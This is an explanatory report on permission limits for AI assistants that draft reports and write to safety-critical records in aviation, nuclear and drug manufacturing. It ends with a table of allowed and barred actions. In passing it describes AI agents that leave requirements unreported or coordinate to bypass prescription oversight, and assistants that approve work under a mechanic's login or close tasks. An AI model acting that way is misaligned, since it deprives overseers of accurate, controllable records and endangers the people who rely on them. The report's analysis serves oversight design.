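# Permission limits for AI assistants that draft reports and write to records in safety-critical industries

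## What these assistants do and what official records are for

Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and drug manufacturing all depend on written records, such as inspection reports, logbook entries, patient notes and batch records. Companies in these industries have started using AI assistants that examine images, draft reports and propose record entries. Permission limits are the rules on what such an assistant may do without a person, including which systems it may read, where it may write, and which steps it may not take. Approving work and changing records most need rules, because other people will act on the result without redoing the work behind it.

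In this report, an official record is the document or database entry that an organisation and its regulator rely on as the account of what someone did or found. A draft is text or data proposed for an official record, and it has no effect until a person accepts it. Drafts on paper are easy to keep separate from official records, but this gets harder when the same software can write to both.

### From image to draft

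An assistant of this kind can contain up to three pieces of software, and they fail in different ways.

An image model is a program trained on labelled pictures to mark places in new pictures that resemble known defects. Aiir Edge, made by the Amsterdam company Aiir Innovations, is a fairly typical example. It runs on a borescope, a camera on a thin probe that lets inspectors see inside an engine without taking it apart. According to Baker Hughes' *Aiir Edge Hot (v7.0) User Guide*, Aiir trained the model on more than a thousand hours of borescope footage. When the model detects something in live video, a yellow border appears around the screen, and the inspector can display a box around the spot and a confidence value. Every detection in live video is labelled "Finding". To review or edit detections, the inspector freezes the frame and can then accept or reject each box, redraw it, change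 its category (for example, from erosion to crack), or add a defect the model missed.

In its guide, Baker Hughes says that the confidence value indicates how closely a prediction resembles the training data, and warns that it is not the probability that the prediction is correct. A value of 90 therefore does not mean that nine in ten such boxes surround real damage. Baker Hughes also tells users not to rely on the software to find everything, and rates its detection of cracks in the combustor as "Average" (40 to 60%). The software cannot measure what it finds. Aiir checked the model on thousands of images, but the engine manufacturers have not formally validated it.

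A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a given text plausibly. It can turn a list of findings and an inspector's rough notes into a report in the house style. It works only from that text and has no access to the engine, so if the notes omit a blade number, it may leave a gap or supply a plausible but wrong number. Automatic reports don't always need a language model. GE Aerospace's *Blade Inspection Toolkit*, which handles turbine blades on two versions of the GEnx engine, gathers the blades an operator has flagged, along with notes and measurements, into a report at the end of the inspection. An ordinary template could do this without any risk of invented text.

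The third piece is the tool, a software connection through which a model can read from or write to another system. The model only produces text. A program around it recognises certain text as a request, such as to look up an engine's last inspection or add a row to a database, and carries it out. Inspection products already have this kind of connection, whether or not a language model can use it. GE Aerospace lets customers export inspection data to their own data systems, and Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method* describes a cloud link that uploads images live so that staff can compile reports quickly. A connection that only reads can expose data or give the model outdated information, while one that writes can change what people later believe happened to the engine.

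### How later work depends on the record

iFactory's *Aircraft Engine Borescope Inspection Checklist and Reporting Guide*, which is vendor marketing but clear, lists the contents of a good borescope report. They include a statement by a licensed member of the certifying staff on whether the engine may now return to service. The report also refers to earlier findings on the same engine and, for any defect under observation, gives the growth rate and the threshold for action. That growth rate is only as reliable as the earlier records.

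A false entry can cause harm long after it was made. Suppose an entry records a 2 mm crack as 4 mm, a mistake that looks harmless or even cautious at the time. If the crack has grown to 4 mm by the next inspection, the comparison will show no growth, and an inspector who trusts the record will have good reason to leave the part in service. An entry against the wrong blade is even worse, because the next inspector will check the blade named in the record, find it undamaged, and may conclude that the earlier finding was a smudge.

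Engineers use the same history to make repair decisions. Tomorrow's World Today's *GE Aerospace Teaches Robots the Ins and Outs of Repairing Jet Engines* reports that GE Aerospace has robots that scan turbine disks and store every dent and crack under the part's serial number, and that engineers consult these records when they decide whether to repair or scrap the disk. In nuclear plants, EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, expects AI-assisted analysis to make it easier to compare data consistently from one inspection to the next. Comparison can fail even when every entry is honest. Roboflow's *Automated Borescope Inspection AI* mentions two inspections whose findings cannot be compared because the inspectors logged them differently. This is a reasonable argument for these assistants, since software that words every finding the same way would make the record more useful,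 although it would also repeat its own mistakes consistently.

Safety reports are a little different because analysts mostly use them in bulk. Menzies Aviation, which handles aircraft on the ground, enters all its incidents in one system and analyses them to find its highest risks and direct safety work there, according to EcoOnline, which supplies the software. One badly worded report would hardly affect that analysis, but if a drafting assistant slightly softened every account of a near miss, the company would direct its safety work to the wrong places without any single report looking false.

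### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Menzies, also one of the clearer cases of AI drafting, has added a feature called AI Assist to MORSE, the safety system it uses at 347 airports in 65 countries. According to Logupdate Africa's *Menzies Aviation integrates AI into its safety management system* (2026), the feature helps employees prepare reports and investigations. It also checks incident reports for completeness and accuracy and suggests improvements. Menzies says that human oversight will remain central to all safety-critical decisions. A program can judge completeness from the text alone, for example by checking whether the time or the aircraft registration is missing. Accuracy depends on what happened on the apron, and the company's announcement does not explain how the feature checks a report against that. Menzies counted 46,950 hazards in 2025 and credits hazard reports with preventing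 more than 6,800 potential disruptions so far in 2026, including ones from a defective aircraft tyre in Romania and undeclared dangerous goods in Uganda.

Other vendors of safety systems let the software do more than help with wording. AIN's *NATA CS Launches Safety Management System with AI* (2025) describes a product in which generative AI sorts incoming reports and rates the likelihood and severity of each risk before a safety manager reviews them. TrustFlight (2026) plans AI-assisted risk classification for its Centrik system. Letting software rate severity is a bigger step than it looks, because the rating is a judgement that the safety manager is supposed to make, and the software makes it first.

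Aircraft logbook software is among the more limited of these assistants. Users of Bluetail's digital logbooks upload scanned pages, and the AI identifies the entries and sorts them into chronological order, according to AviationPros' *Bluetail Debuts New Digital Logbooks with AI Integration for Aircraft Maintenance Records*. Mechanics can then search by date, part number or aircraft type. The company says this reduces the labour of "back-to-birth" searches, which trace a part's records back to the day it was made. Its announcement does not mention drafting or signing new entries. Filing still carries risk, because if the software puts a page under the wrong engine, a mechanic who searches for it and finds nothing may reasonably assume that the work was never done.

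The most consequential deployment of the group screens inspection data rather than writing. The head of a pressurised water reactor is a thick steel lid with 60 to 80 small openings for metal tubes, and analysts look for cracks there by reading ultrasonic echoes. The data for one head is equivalent to four miles, nearly all of it unremarkable. In 2025 the Swedish utility Vattenfall used an image-model approach at its Ringhals plant to screen all of this data before any analyst looked at it, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw developed the system, and the Swedish Qualification Centre qualified it for the job, according to ASNT, the American society for nondestructive testing. In earlier field trials the model had flagged about 3% of the data. The analysts at Ringhals kept access to the full dataset, and for the first several days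 they checked all of it themselves because they did not trust the software. By the second outage the utility relied on the AI from the start.

EPRI puts the reduction in review effort at up to 95%, and Energy Central's *2025 EPRI Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* repeats the figure. A reduction that large must come from people reading less. Vattenfall gave the software influence over where analysts look, which a rule covering only writing would not limit. Fully automated examination is further off. PNNL (2025), an American national laboratory working for the US nuclear regulator, describes current research as focused on assisted analysis.

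Some jet engine inspection software both analyses images and drafts reports. Pratt & Whitney (2026) announced in July that it was acquiring Aiir and extending its use of Aiir's software. It has used the software on the V2500 airliner engine and completed pilots on the GTF and the military F135. The company claims that assessments are faster and more repeatable and that reports take minutes, but the announcement gives no error rates. According to Geekweek's *Pratt & Whitney rozwija wykorzystanie AI do przeglądu silników lotniczych*, the software flags possible damage and generates the inspection report, while a person still makes the final decision.

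Pratt & Whitney also advertises that the software adapts to inspectors' feedback and improves over time. EPRI regards this as disqualifying in a reactor. The Ringhals model stays frozen after qualification so that the same data always gives the same output. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told EPRI Journal that "qualification would be impossible" with a model that kept evolving in the field. The two positions may be compatible, since an engine maker could collect feedback continuously and release tested, frozen versions periodically, but the announcement doesn't specify whether Pratt & Whitney does so.

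### A nick on a compressor blade

A single engine inspection illustrates most of the difficulties. A mechanic feeds a borescope into the compressor, the part of a jet engine where rows of blades squeeze the incoming air, and turns the rotor slowly so that each blade passes the camera. On one blade, an image model draws a box around a nick in the leading edge, perhaps made by a stone from the runway. A nick concentrates stress and can start a fatigue crack. The mechanic measures it because the engine's manual sets limits on the size and position of acceptable nicks. A language model takes the box, the measurement and the mechanic's notes and drafts the inspection report. It then uses a tool to propose a maintenance entry that identifies the engine and the blade, describes the damage and states the action taken.

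The assistant in this case is a composite of features that vendors already advertise. The guide for Aiir Edge Hot covers the combustor and the coated parts of the high-pressure turbine, so a compressor blade would need the Cold version of the software. Roboflow offers to detect nicks on compressor blades, and Aiir's *Simplifying Borescope Inspections* describes a service in which the customer uploads video and gets back a report that highlights the damage. The nearest advertised feature to the last step, the proposed entry, is the data export in GE Aerospace's toolkit.

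Drafting a report seems harmless for an assistant to do, unlike writing an entry directly into the engine's logbook. Some cases in between are harder to judge, such as correcting a serial number or writing "within limits" in a field meant for a description. "Within limits" is a disposition, which is a decision to accept, repair, reject or restrict an item based on a finding. Rolls-Royce says its AI apps "aid the sentencing of observations", and sentencing is a workshop word for much the same decision. It is hard to say in general how much an app can aid that decision before it has in effect made it.

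Approval is a statement by an authorised person, usually signed, that work or a document meets its requirements and may be relied on. In aircraft inspection, experienced inspectors remain responsible for deciding airworthiness, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. Vendors agree. Ideagen's *Aviation safety, effective and efficient SMS* promises that safety professionals "review every output and approve every action" of its assistant. That promise is easy to make, and experiments are needed to show whether a tired mechanic at the end of a shift checks a fluent, well-laid-out draft against the blade.

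A small design choice in the borescope software can affect what the record preserves. According to the Baker Hughes guide, a box that the mechanic rejects disappears from view but stays in the file, and anyone can restore it later. However, when someone reanalyses the same image with a newer version of the model, the new output overwrites the earlier acceptances and rejections. If the blade fails a year later and that image is the only record, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the mechanic dismissed the nick or never saw a box around it.

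Justifying the use of the assistant takes more evidence than the image model's detection rate, which covers only the first step, finding the damage. The model can find a nick and the mechanic can measure it correctly, but the draft can still put it on blade 32 when the damage is on blade 23.

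## Why approval of work is reserved for a qualified person

When a licensed mechanic signs the entry that wrongly places the nick on blade 32, the mechanic vouches for the drafting error.

Approval is the authorised person's statement that others may rely on the work. It comes after drafting, checking and recommending, although these can involve the same words. Suppose the engine manual allows nicks up to 0.5 mm deep on the leading edge of a blade. An assistant that writes "nick on leading edge, 0.4 mm deep" is drafting. If it compares that depth with the manual's limit and shows a green tick, it is checking. If it then adds "return to service", it is recommending, and the mechanic still has to decide. The mechanic approves the work by signing, and the airline, the pilot and the next inspector can then act without examining the blade themselves.

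A software action is an approval, whatever its label, if people may then rely on the work without any further human decision. For example, a program that marks an inspection "reviewed" has in effect approved the engine if the airline's planning system then lists that engine as available.

### What a signature does

A signature ties the approval to one person. *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) covers electronic records that companies keep under the rules of the FDA, the American drug regulator. Each electronic signature must be unique to one individual, and nobody else may ever use it. The company must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

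The stated meaning of a signature matters because someone who signs as author has not approved anything. The trade journal BioPharm International answered a company whose auditor had complained about its documents. The documents listed the names and titles of up to ten reviewers, but the company had never defined what each one was supposed to review. Ten such signatures may give less assurance than one, because each signer can assume that someone else checked the numbers.

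In aviation, the signature also shows that the signer is competent and authorised. An American mechanic adds a certificate number and the kind of certificate. In Europe, according to the training firm Sofema's *145.A.35 — Certifying staff and support staff*, the people who release aircraft need a licence for that type of aircraft and an authorisation from their employer that defines what they may certify. Support staff can do the work but cannot sign the release.

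Finally, signing makes a person responsible for the record. Part 11 requires companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their electronic signatures, and controls that stop signers from easily disowning a record. Mechanics seem to take this responsibility seriously. In *Aircraft Return to Service Statements*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, maintenance manager Doug Gordon warns that people treat even an unintentional logbook error as dishonest, and that the consequences can be serious.

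### Returning an aircraft to service

eCFR's *§ 91.407 Operation after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* prohibits anyone from operating an American aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved it for return to service. eCFR's *§ 43.5 Approval for return to service after maintenance* requires the record entry to be made before that approval. An assistant that drafts entries is therefore working on the step just before approval.

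eCFR's *§ 43.9 Content, form, and disposition of maintenance* lists the contents of an ordinary entry. It needs a description of the work, the completion date, and the name of the person who did the work if someone else approves it. If the work is satisfactory, the approver adds a signature and certificate details. That signature "constitutes the approval for return to service only for the work performed". A mechanic who smooths out the nick and signs has approved that repair and has not vouched for the rest of the engine.

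The American aviation regulator (FAA, 2025) recommends that maintenance records include enough detail for a person unfamiliar with the job to understand what the mechanic did and how. It also warns that insufficient records may invalidate the aircraft's airworthiness certificate, so a bad draft can ground an aircraft even if the repair was done correctly.

The rule on who may approve work, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 43.7 Persons authorized to approve aircraft*, prohibits approval by anyone outside a list of exceptions, including certified mechanics, repair stations, manufacturers, airlines, and private pilots who have done simple preventive maintenance. Software is not on the list, so the rule excludes an AI assistant just as it excludes a skilled person with no licence. The omission is hardly a considered judgment on AI, since the FAA last amended § 43.9, the companion rule on entries,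 in 2004.

The European equivalent of this approval is the certificate of release to service. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014) defines "certifying staff" as the personnel responsible for releasing an aircraft or component after maintenance. Under the regulation's Part-145, which governs maintenance organisations, these staff may issue the certificate on the organisation's behalf only if there are no known non-compliances that endanger flight safety.

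A small change in the wording of Part-145 bears directly on whether AI may verify maintenance work. The older text allowed release "when it has been verified" that the organisation had done the work properly, without saying who had to verify it. Sofema Aviation Services' *Considerations Related to Forthcoming Changes to EASA Part 145.A.50* quotes the amended version, which allows certifying staff to issue the certificate when "that certifying staff has verified" the work. Sofema reads this as making the signer responsible for the verification. The British regulator's version, the CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, still uses the older phrase. Read literally, the British text would let a program verify the work as long as a person issued the certificate. The EU text makes that much harder to defend, although it presumably still lets the signer use software as an aid, just as mechanics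 use measuring instruments.

British guidance also shows that a release can require judgement. According to CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance*, the certificate should state that the aircraft or component "is considered ready for release to service" and identify the person who issued it. CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* gives examples of conditions that endanger flight safety, including an overdue airworthiness directive (a mandatory safety instruction) and "significant cracking" of primary structure. A program can find an overdue directive by comparing dates, but the person who signs has to decide whether a crack is significant, which is harder.

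### The drug maker's quality unit

In drug manufacturing, a department holds the power of approval. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every drug maker to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It must review and approve all of a batch's production records before the batch leaves the factory, according to eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*.

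The unit therefore approves documents as well as products. This matters for AI because an assistant is more likely to write a specification than to mix a drug, and an error in the specification can affect every batch the company makes from it.

### The Purolea letter

In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. According to BioSpace, it was apparently the agency's first warning letter to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing. FDA investigators had visited the lab from 28 to 30 October 2025.

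According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2 April 2026), the owner of Purolea told investigators that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. Purolea used them to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the templates for making and documenting each batch. The firm did not review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the manufacturing rules. FDA cited that failure as a violation of § 211.22(c), which covers approval of procedures and specifications.

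The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When they pointed this out, the owner said she had not known it was legally required because the AI agent had never told her.

Only someone who already knows the rules will notice that a draft is missing a requirement. A careful proofreader can catch a wrong number by comparing the draft with its source, but a missing requirement leaves nothing on the page to compare. The regulatory attorney Kalie Richardson made much the same point about the firm in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, telling Eglovitch (2026) that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong".

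Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote to it. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, FDA requires an authorised human representative of the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent", which covers advice as well as finished documents. FDA said the firm should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before trying to resolve its compliance status. It also asked how Purolea would verify the drugs that were still on the market and within their expiry dates.

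Purolea's use of AI was only one of its problems. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Purolea also sold products labelled for shingles and genital herpes that FDA regarded as unapproved new drugs. AI did not cause the unsanitary conditions, and we can learn little from this case about how AI affects a competent manufacturer.

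The case is good evidence that existing rules cover AI-written documents, since FDA cited a paragraph that applies equally to documents written by employees. James Boiani, another attorney, told BioSpace that he considered it "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". He also blamed the replacement of people with software, but this is harder to confirm because FDA does not describe any competent staff whom the software replaced.

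FDA allows firms to draft documents with AI, since it wrote about what a firm must do "if you use AI as an aid in document creation". Eglovitch quotes Richardson making the same point. Richardson also called the AI's work completely inaccurate, but FDA did not identify an error in any particular AI-written document. The violation was the missing review, and it would have been a violation even if every document had been correct.

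### The argument from responsibility

The existing rules keep AI from approving work, but they might simply be out of date. The case for keeping them that way is short:

1. Approval needs someone who is answerable for it, qualified to judge the work, and able to refuse.
2. An AI system is not answerable.
3. So an AI system may not approve.

The rules clearly support the conditions in the first premise. Accountability policies and unique signatures make the signer answerable, and licences are evidence of qualification. The signer can also refuse approval. The quality unit can reject a batch, and eCFR's *§ 43.11 Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections* provides for disapproving an aircraft as well as approving it. A signer who could not refuse would have to sign whether the blade was sound or cracked, so the signature would carry no information about its condition.

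Requiring an approver to be qualified and able to refuse probably won't exclude AI forever. An image model might one day judge nicks better than licensed inspectors, and a developer can program a system to withhold approval. The two requirements are at least as useful for excluding unsuitable people. Purolea's owner was answerable for her firm's procedures and could have rejected any of them, but she didn't know the rules well enough to judge them.

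The argument therefore depends mostly on answerability, which means that a person can explain a decision when questioned and stands to lose something if it was careless. An investigator can ask the mechanic why the nick seemed acceptable, and the mechanic may lose a certificate or a job. A language model can also produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not match how it produced the original output. Its developer can retrain it, and a regulator can forbid its use. These remedies are useful, but the prospect of them does not make the model check the next draft more carefully.

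One objection is that organisations can bear the liability. American rules already let them approve work. Section 43.7 lists repair stations and manufacturers alongside individual mechanics, and eCFR's *§ 135.437 Authority to perform and approve maintenance, preventive maintenance, and alterations* gives commuter and charter operators a similar power. If an airline is willing to pay for its software's mistakes, requiring a mechanic's signature may seem pointless.

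This objection exposes a gap in the argument. Even if an AI system can't be answerable, someone else can be answerable for it. To exclude AI approval, the first premise must be that whoever answers for a decision also made it. The amended European rule comes close to this stronger premise, because certifying staff sign on behalf of the organisation but must have verified the work themselves. The premise also has a practical basis, because a person who will have to answer for a particular engine has a reason to look at it before the flight, whereas compensation comes only after an accident.

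FAA guidance allows one person to do the work and another to approve it, so approvers already rely on people whose work they can't fully watch. Those people are also answerable for the work, and under § 43.9 the entry names the person who did it. If an approver relies on an assistant's claim that a nick is within limits, nobody has answered for that claim until the approver checks it.

The second objection is that software already passes and fails items in production. A packing line might weigh each bottle and push the light ones off the belt without anyone deciding about individual bottles, so it seems arbitrary to forbid software from accepting a blade.

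Part of the answer is that people still check the work before and after the machine. The quality unit approves the specification beforehand and reviews the production records before the batch leaves. The weighing machine applies a limit that someone else set, and anyone can repeat the measurement. Part 11 also requires companies to validate their electronic record systems, and BioSpace quotes the attorney Vernessa Pollard as saying that the FDA expects the same of AI software for each specific manufacturing use. A scale is much easier to validate than a program that drafts free text about whatever an inspector finds.

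That reply only partly answers the objection. A frozen image model with a fixed threshold is more like a scale than a language model is, and a regulator could in principle treat it like a scale. The argument supports a firm ban on AI releasing an engine or a batch, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on automatic sorting within a process that people have approved and whose results they review. Whether a machine should ever make the final decision depends on evidence about particular systems.

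The most damaging objection is that a human signature can be a formality. The documents with up to ten reviewers show how easily this can happen without AI. If a mechanic signs whatever the assistant produces, the company has someone to blame but no additional safety. It may even be worse off than with no signature, because the next reader will assume a qualified person checked the blade.

A careless signature breaks the rules, so a regulator can punish the person who signed, whereas an AI approval would leave nobody to punish. But the regulator may learn of the carelessness only after something has gone wrong. Responsibility is a reason to have a qualified person approve the work, but it doesn't guarantee that they will check it properly, which depends on how people behave with drafts in front of them. A company that bars its assistant from approving work but gives the mechanic ten seconds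 per report keeps a person responsible without giving them time for a proper check.

### Signature blocks, borrowed logins and bulk approval

An assistant that fills in the signature block is usually still drafting, even though it looks as if it is approving work. According to NBAA, Joel Felker, who manages a Gulfstream G650, keeps a library of pre-drafted return-to-service statements, but the library does not approve the aircraft. Similarly, an assistant can type the mechanic's name and certificate number without approving the work, as long as the signature space stays empty and every system treats the entry as unsigned.

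The assistant should not insert a stored image of the mechanic's signature, because the next reader will see a completed approval. In drug manufacturing, Part 11 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy the signature elsewhere by ordinary means to falsify a record. The system should also record the time when the person signs, because a time filled in earlier by the assistant would be a guess.

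Clicking "approve" under a person's login is a much clearer violation. Under Part 11, only the genuine owner may use a password-based signature, and the controls must ensure that nobody else can use it unless at least two people work together. An assistant working in a browser where the mechanic is still logged in could defeat this control alone. Britain's CAA follows the same principle in its guidance for light aircraft, *AMC1 ML.A.801(e) Aircraft certificate of release to service*. It wants to be satisfied that only the particular person can issue an electronic release, for example with a personal card and a PIN that nobody else knows.

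It is simpler and safer to keep the assistant away from the approval button altogether, even when the mechanic has told it to approve a draft. Part 11 does define an electronic signature partly as something an individual has "authorized", and a mechanic who reads one draft and tells the assistant to approve it has made a real decision. But the rule that only the owner may use the signature still applies. The record would also look identical if the mechanic had said "approve anything that seems fine" without reading the drafts, and it would then show a human judgement that never took place.

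Bulk approval of fifty drafts is a harder problem because a qualified person does sign each one. For a series of signings in one session, Part 11 requires all the signature components, such as a user name and password, for the first signing, and at least one component that only the signer can use for each later one. Typing a password fifty times slows the signer down a little, but it does not prove that anyone read the drafts. Someone who signs all fifty in five minutes spends an average of six seconds on each.

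Bulk approval should not be banned outright. The CAA guidance allows one release certificate to summarise extensive maintenance if it refers to a work pack with the full details, so a single signature can legitimately cover many tasks. However, the signer must have verified each of them. A mechanic who has just changed fifty identical filters may be able to vouch for them together, but fifty drafts about different blades need a separate judgement for each, and the software should make the signer open each draft alongside its image.

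Even the entries for filters need some care. Bill Kamm, a director of maintenance quoted by NBAA, says wrong part and serial numbers are a common mistake in such entries. The usual remedy is to have the technical data at hand when signing. Fifty tired mechanics would probably make different mistakes, some of which would stand out. But if one assistant picks up the wrong engine serial number at the start, all fifty drafts may repeat it, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

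## Drafting, entering and correcting: what an assistant may write

A wrong serial number in fifty drafts harms nobody while the drafts wait for a mechanic to review them, but it becomes dangerous once it is in the engine's record, where planners and later inspectors will use it. Write access, the technical ability to create, change or delete data in a system, covers several actions with very different consequences.

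### Seven ways to write

The mildest kind of write is saving a draft in a staging area, a separate store where drafts wait for review before anything reaches the official record. Only the reviewing mechanic relies on the draft, and can discard it. Saving the draft should also trigger no other action, though this depends on the other software. If the airline's planning program reads the staging area to order spare blades early, the draft has an effect before anyone accepts it.

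Creating an entry shows the finding to everyone who uses the record, including the next inspector and the engineers who decide on repairs. It may also start a follow-up inspection or a parts order. A person can later mark the entry as wrong, but anyone who has already relied on it may not find out.

Adding to an existing entry gives the addition the authority of what was already there, although it seems milder because the original words survive, the addition is easy to remove, and it usually triggers no further action. If a mechanic signed an entry on Monday and the assistant attaches another photograph on Tuesday, readers will probably assume that the mechanic looked at the photograph.

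Correcting an entry changes what later readers believe. It can also change calculations that use the old value, such as the growth rate of a crack. Someone can undo the correction only if the system has kept the old value.

Deleting an entry is worse than writing a wrong one, because people rely on the record being complete. An inspector can check a wrong entry against the engine, but has nothing to check if the entry is gone. Deletion may also cancel follow-up work. The entry might be recoverable from a backup, but only if someone knows to look for it.

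Changing a status or code mostly affects planners and other programs, which use it to sort and schedule work. Closing a task is the extreme case, because everyone who sees it will assume no work remains. A user can reverse either change in a second, but both are likely to trigger other changes immediately, such as a longer inspection interval or the engine's return to the list of available engines.

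### The reversibility test

Restoring data doesn't reverse what people did in the meantime, so a more useful test is whether someone would notice the change, and could restore the earlier state, before any person or program acts on it. A draft in a proper staging area passes this test, but a "closed" flag on an inspection does not. The flag is easy to reset, but the engine may have flown forty times before anyone notices that the blade wasn't inspected.

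Medicines regulators use a related idea. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, helped write *Chapter 4*, the 2025 draft revision of the documentation chapter in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft asks companies to consider how much each kind of data affects decisions and product quality, how easily someone could alter or delete the data, and how likely routine review is to reveal the change. The reversibility test adds a deadline, since the review must reveal the change before the engine flies.

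Connections between programs make the test harder to apply. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, describes a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent that unintentionally coordinate to authorise a prescription without the required oversight. Each agent's action might look acceptable by itself. A company therefore has to find out what every other program does with a field before letting an assistant write to it.

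### Why small fields matter

Suppose the engine manual allows a blade with the 0.4 mm nick to stay in service if someone inspects it again within 50 flights. The assistant writes 50 in the report's text but enters 500 in the field for the next inspection. The planning software builds its work list only from that field, so the blade can fly 450 times after its inspection was due, even though the text gives the right interval. If the system treats due dates as administrative data that need no signature, the inspection can be postponed without anyone's approval.

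A severity code can have the same effect. One wrong digit might move a crack from tonight's list to next month's, and a "closed" flag would take it off the list. A reader might question a low code next to the words "crack, growing", but a program that sorts by code uses only the code. A rule that lets the assistant edit "notes" but not "certificates" is therefore too crude, because it protects the documents that look official but still lets the assistant change the due date.

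The source of a code also matters. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published in July by MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, covers software that listens to consultations and produces text. In one example, the software suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. MHRA treats this as administrative help, provided the software matches codes to terms mentioned explicitly in the conversation and doesn't deduce a diagnosis from hints.

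The same distinction applies to engines. An assistant copies a judgement when it enters a 2 because the mechanic said "category 2", but makes its own when it chooses the 2 from a photograph.

### What the integrity rules require

American aviation law on record integrity is mostly about dishonesty. Until November 2025, the maintenance rule, 14 CFR 43.12, prohibited making fraudulent or intentionally false entries and copying or altering a record for a fraudulent purpose (Code of Federal Regulations, *Maintenance records*). The FAA has since replaced § 43.12 with a general rule on falsification.

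FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) adds § 3.403, which keeps those prohibitions and also forbids knowingly omitting a material fact or causing its omission. The section covers any paper or electronic document kept, made or used to show compliance, as well as data plates and marked parts. ARSA, the repair stations' association, concluded from its initial review that the substance had not changed for maintenance personnel, although § 43.12 did not list omissions.

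An assistant that invents a blade number does not commit falsification under the FAA's § 3.403, because the rule applies to persons and depends on what they knew. AviationPros' *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA’s New Rules on Falsification* lists knowledge of falsity and intent to deceive among the criteria for intentional falsification. But the rule also covers a person who causes a false statement, so a manager who told an assistant to fill every empty date field with something plausible would probably be responsible for the false entries.

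Honest mistakes come under § 3.405. The FAA first proposed to prohibit material incorrect statements, but dropped this after industry groups objected that it would punish honest errors and discourage people from reporting safety problems. Under the final version, the FAA may suspend or withdraw a certificate or approval if an incorrect statement or omission was material to it. A company could therefore lose an approval over a number an assistant invented, even if nobody lied.

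South Africa is stricter than the United States about alterations. *Falsification, reproduction or alteration of maintenance documents* (Civil Aviation Regulations, 2011) prohibits altering maintenance records "unless it is justifiable to do so". An assistant that tidied up old entries there would need to justify the changes. Under the American rule, tidying in good faith is not falsification, even if it destroys evidence.

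Rules for drug manufacturing deal more directly with what a record should look like after a correction. The usual summary is ALCOA, which stands for attributable (a reader can tell who made the entry), legible, contemporaneous (made at the time of the work), original (the first recording or a faithful copy) and accurate. According to the consultancy Pharma IT, the draft Chapter 4 adopts an extended version, ALCOA++, which also requires records to be complete and consistent, among other things.

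The most important rule for corrections, set out in the FDA's Part 11, is that changes must not obscure previously recorded information. Under the 2011 edition of Chapter 4, anyone who alters an entry should also sign and date the change, keep the original readable and, where appropriate, record the reason. On paper, the operator draws a single line through the wrong number and writes the right one beside it with initials and a date. A database should likewise keep both values.

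The 2025 draft keeps the drug company accountable for the integrity of records that it produces or processes with AI. Its clause on the release of medicines also calls for a system that indicates any changes to critical data. The batch record must identify the operator who performed each significant step, usually by initials. An assistant could fill in those initials from the shift roster, and the record would look complete. But if two operators had swapped shifts, the initials would belong to someone who wasn't there.

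According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, documentation must remain complete and readable throughout its life, whether it is text, image, video or audio. Software like the borescope software, whose new model version overwrites earlier acceptances and rejections, would probably not meet this requirement if a drug maker used it.

The draft is not yet binding. GMP Publishing's *EMA* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for the final version. For veterinary medicines, Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that requirements previously in guidance became directly applicable EU law on 16 July 2026, with an annex on computerised systems and data integrity.

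### Permissions for the borescope assistant

The permissions below are inferred from these rules and the reversibility test, as applied to the nick on the compressor blade. No regulator has issued them. "After confirmation" means the mechanic sees the exact change, including any old value, and accepts it before it takes effect.

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft report in the staging area | Allowed | The mechanic can discard it, and no other program uses it |
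| Flag a suspected error or duplicate for the mechanic | Allowed | The record stays as it was |
| Create the maintenance entry | After confirmation | Later inspectors will rely on the blade number and measurement |
| Attach an image to an existing entry | After confirmation | A picture of the wrong blade would gain the authority of the entry |
| Add a correction to a signed entry, with the original still readable | After confirmation | A named person has to vouch for the new value and give the reason |
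| Enter a severity code | After confirmation | Other programs schedule work by it |
| Enter the first date for reinspection | After confirmation | A wrong date can delay the inspection without anyone noticing |
| Postpone an inspection that is already scheduled | Barred | The assistant would be relaxing a safety decision that a person made |
| Close the inspection task | Barred | The engine disappears from the list where someone might notice the mistake |
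| Overwrite or delete an entry or image | Barred | Later readers lose the evidence they need to find the error |

The assistant may create an entry after confirmation, but it may not close a task, because doing so would save the mechanic little work. Drafting an entry takes several minutes, so the assistant's help is useful there. The mechanic can close a task with one click, almost as quickly as confirming that the assistant should close it.

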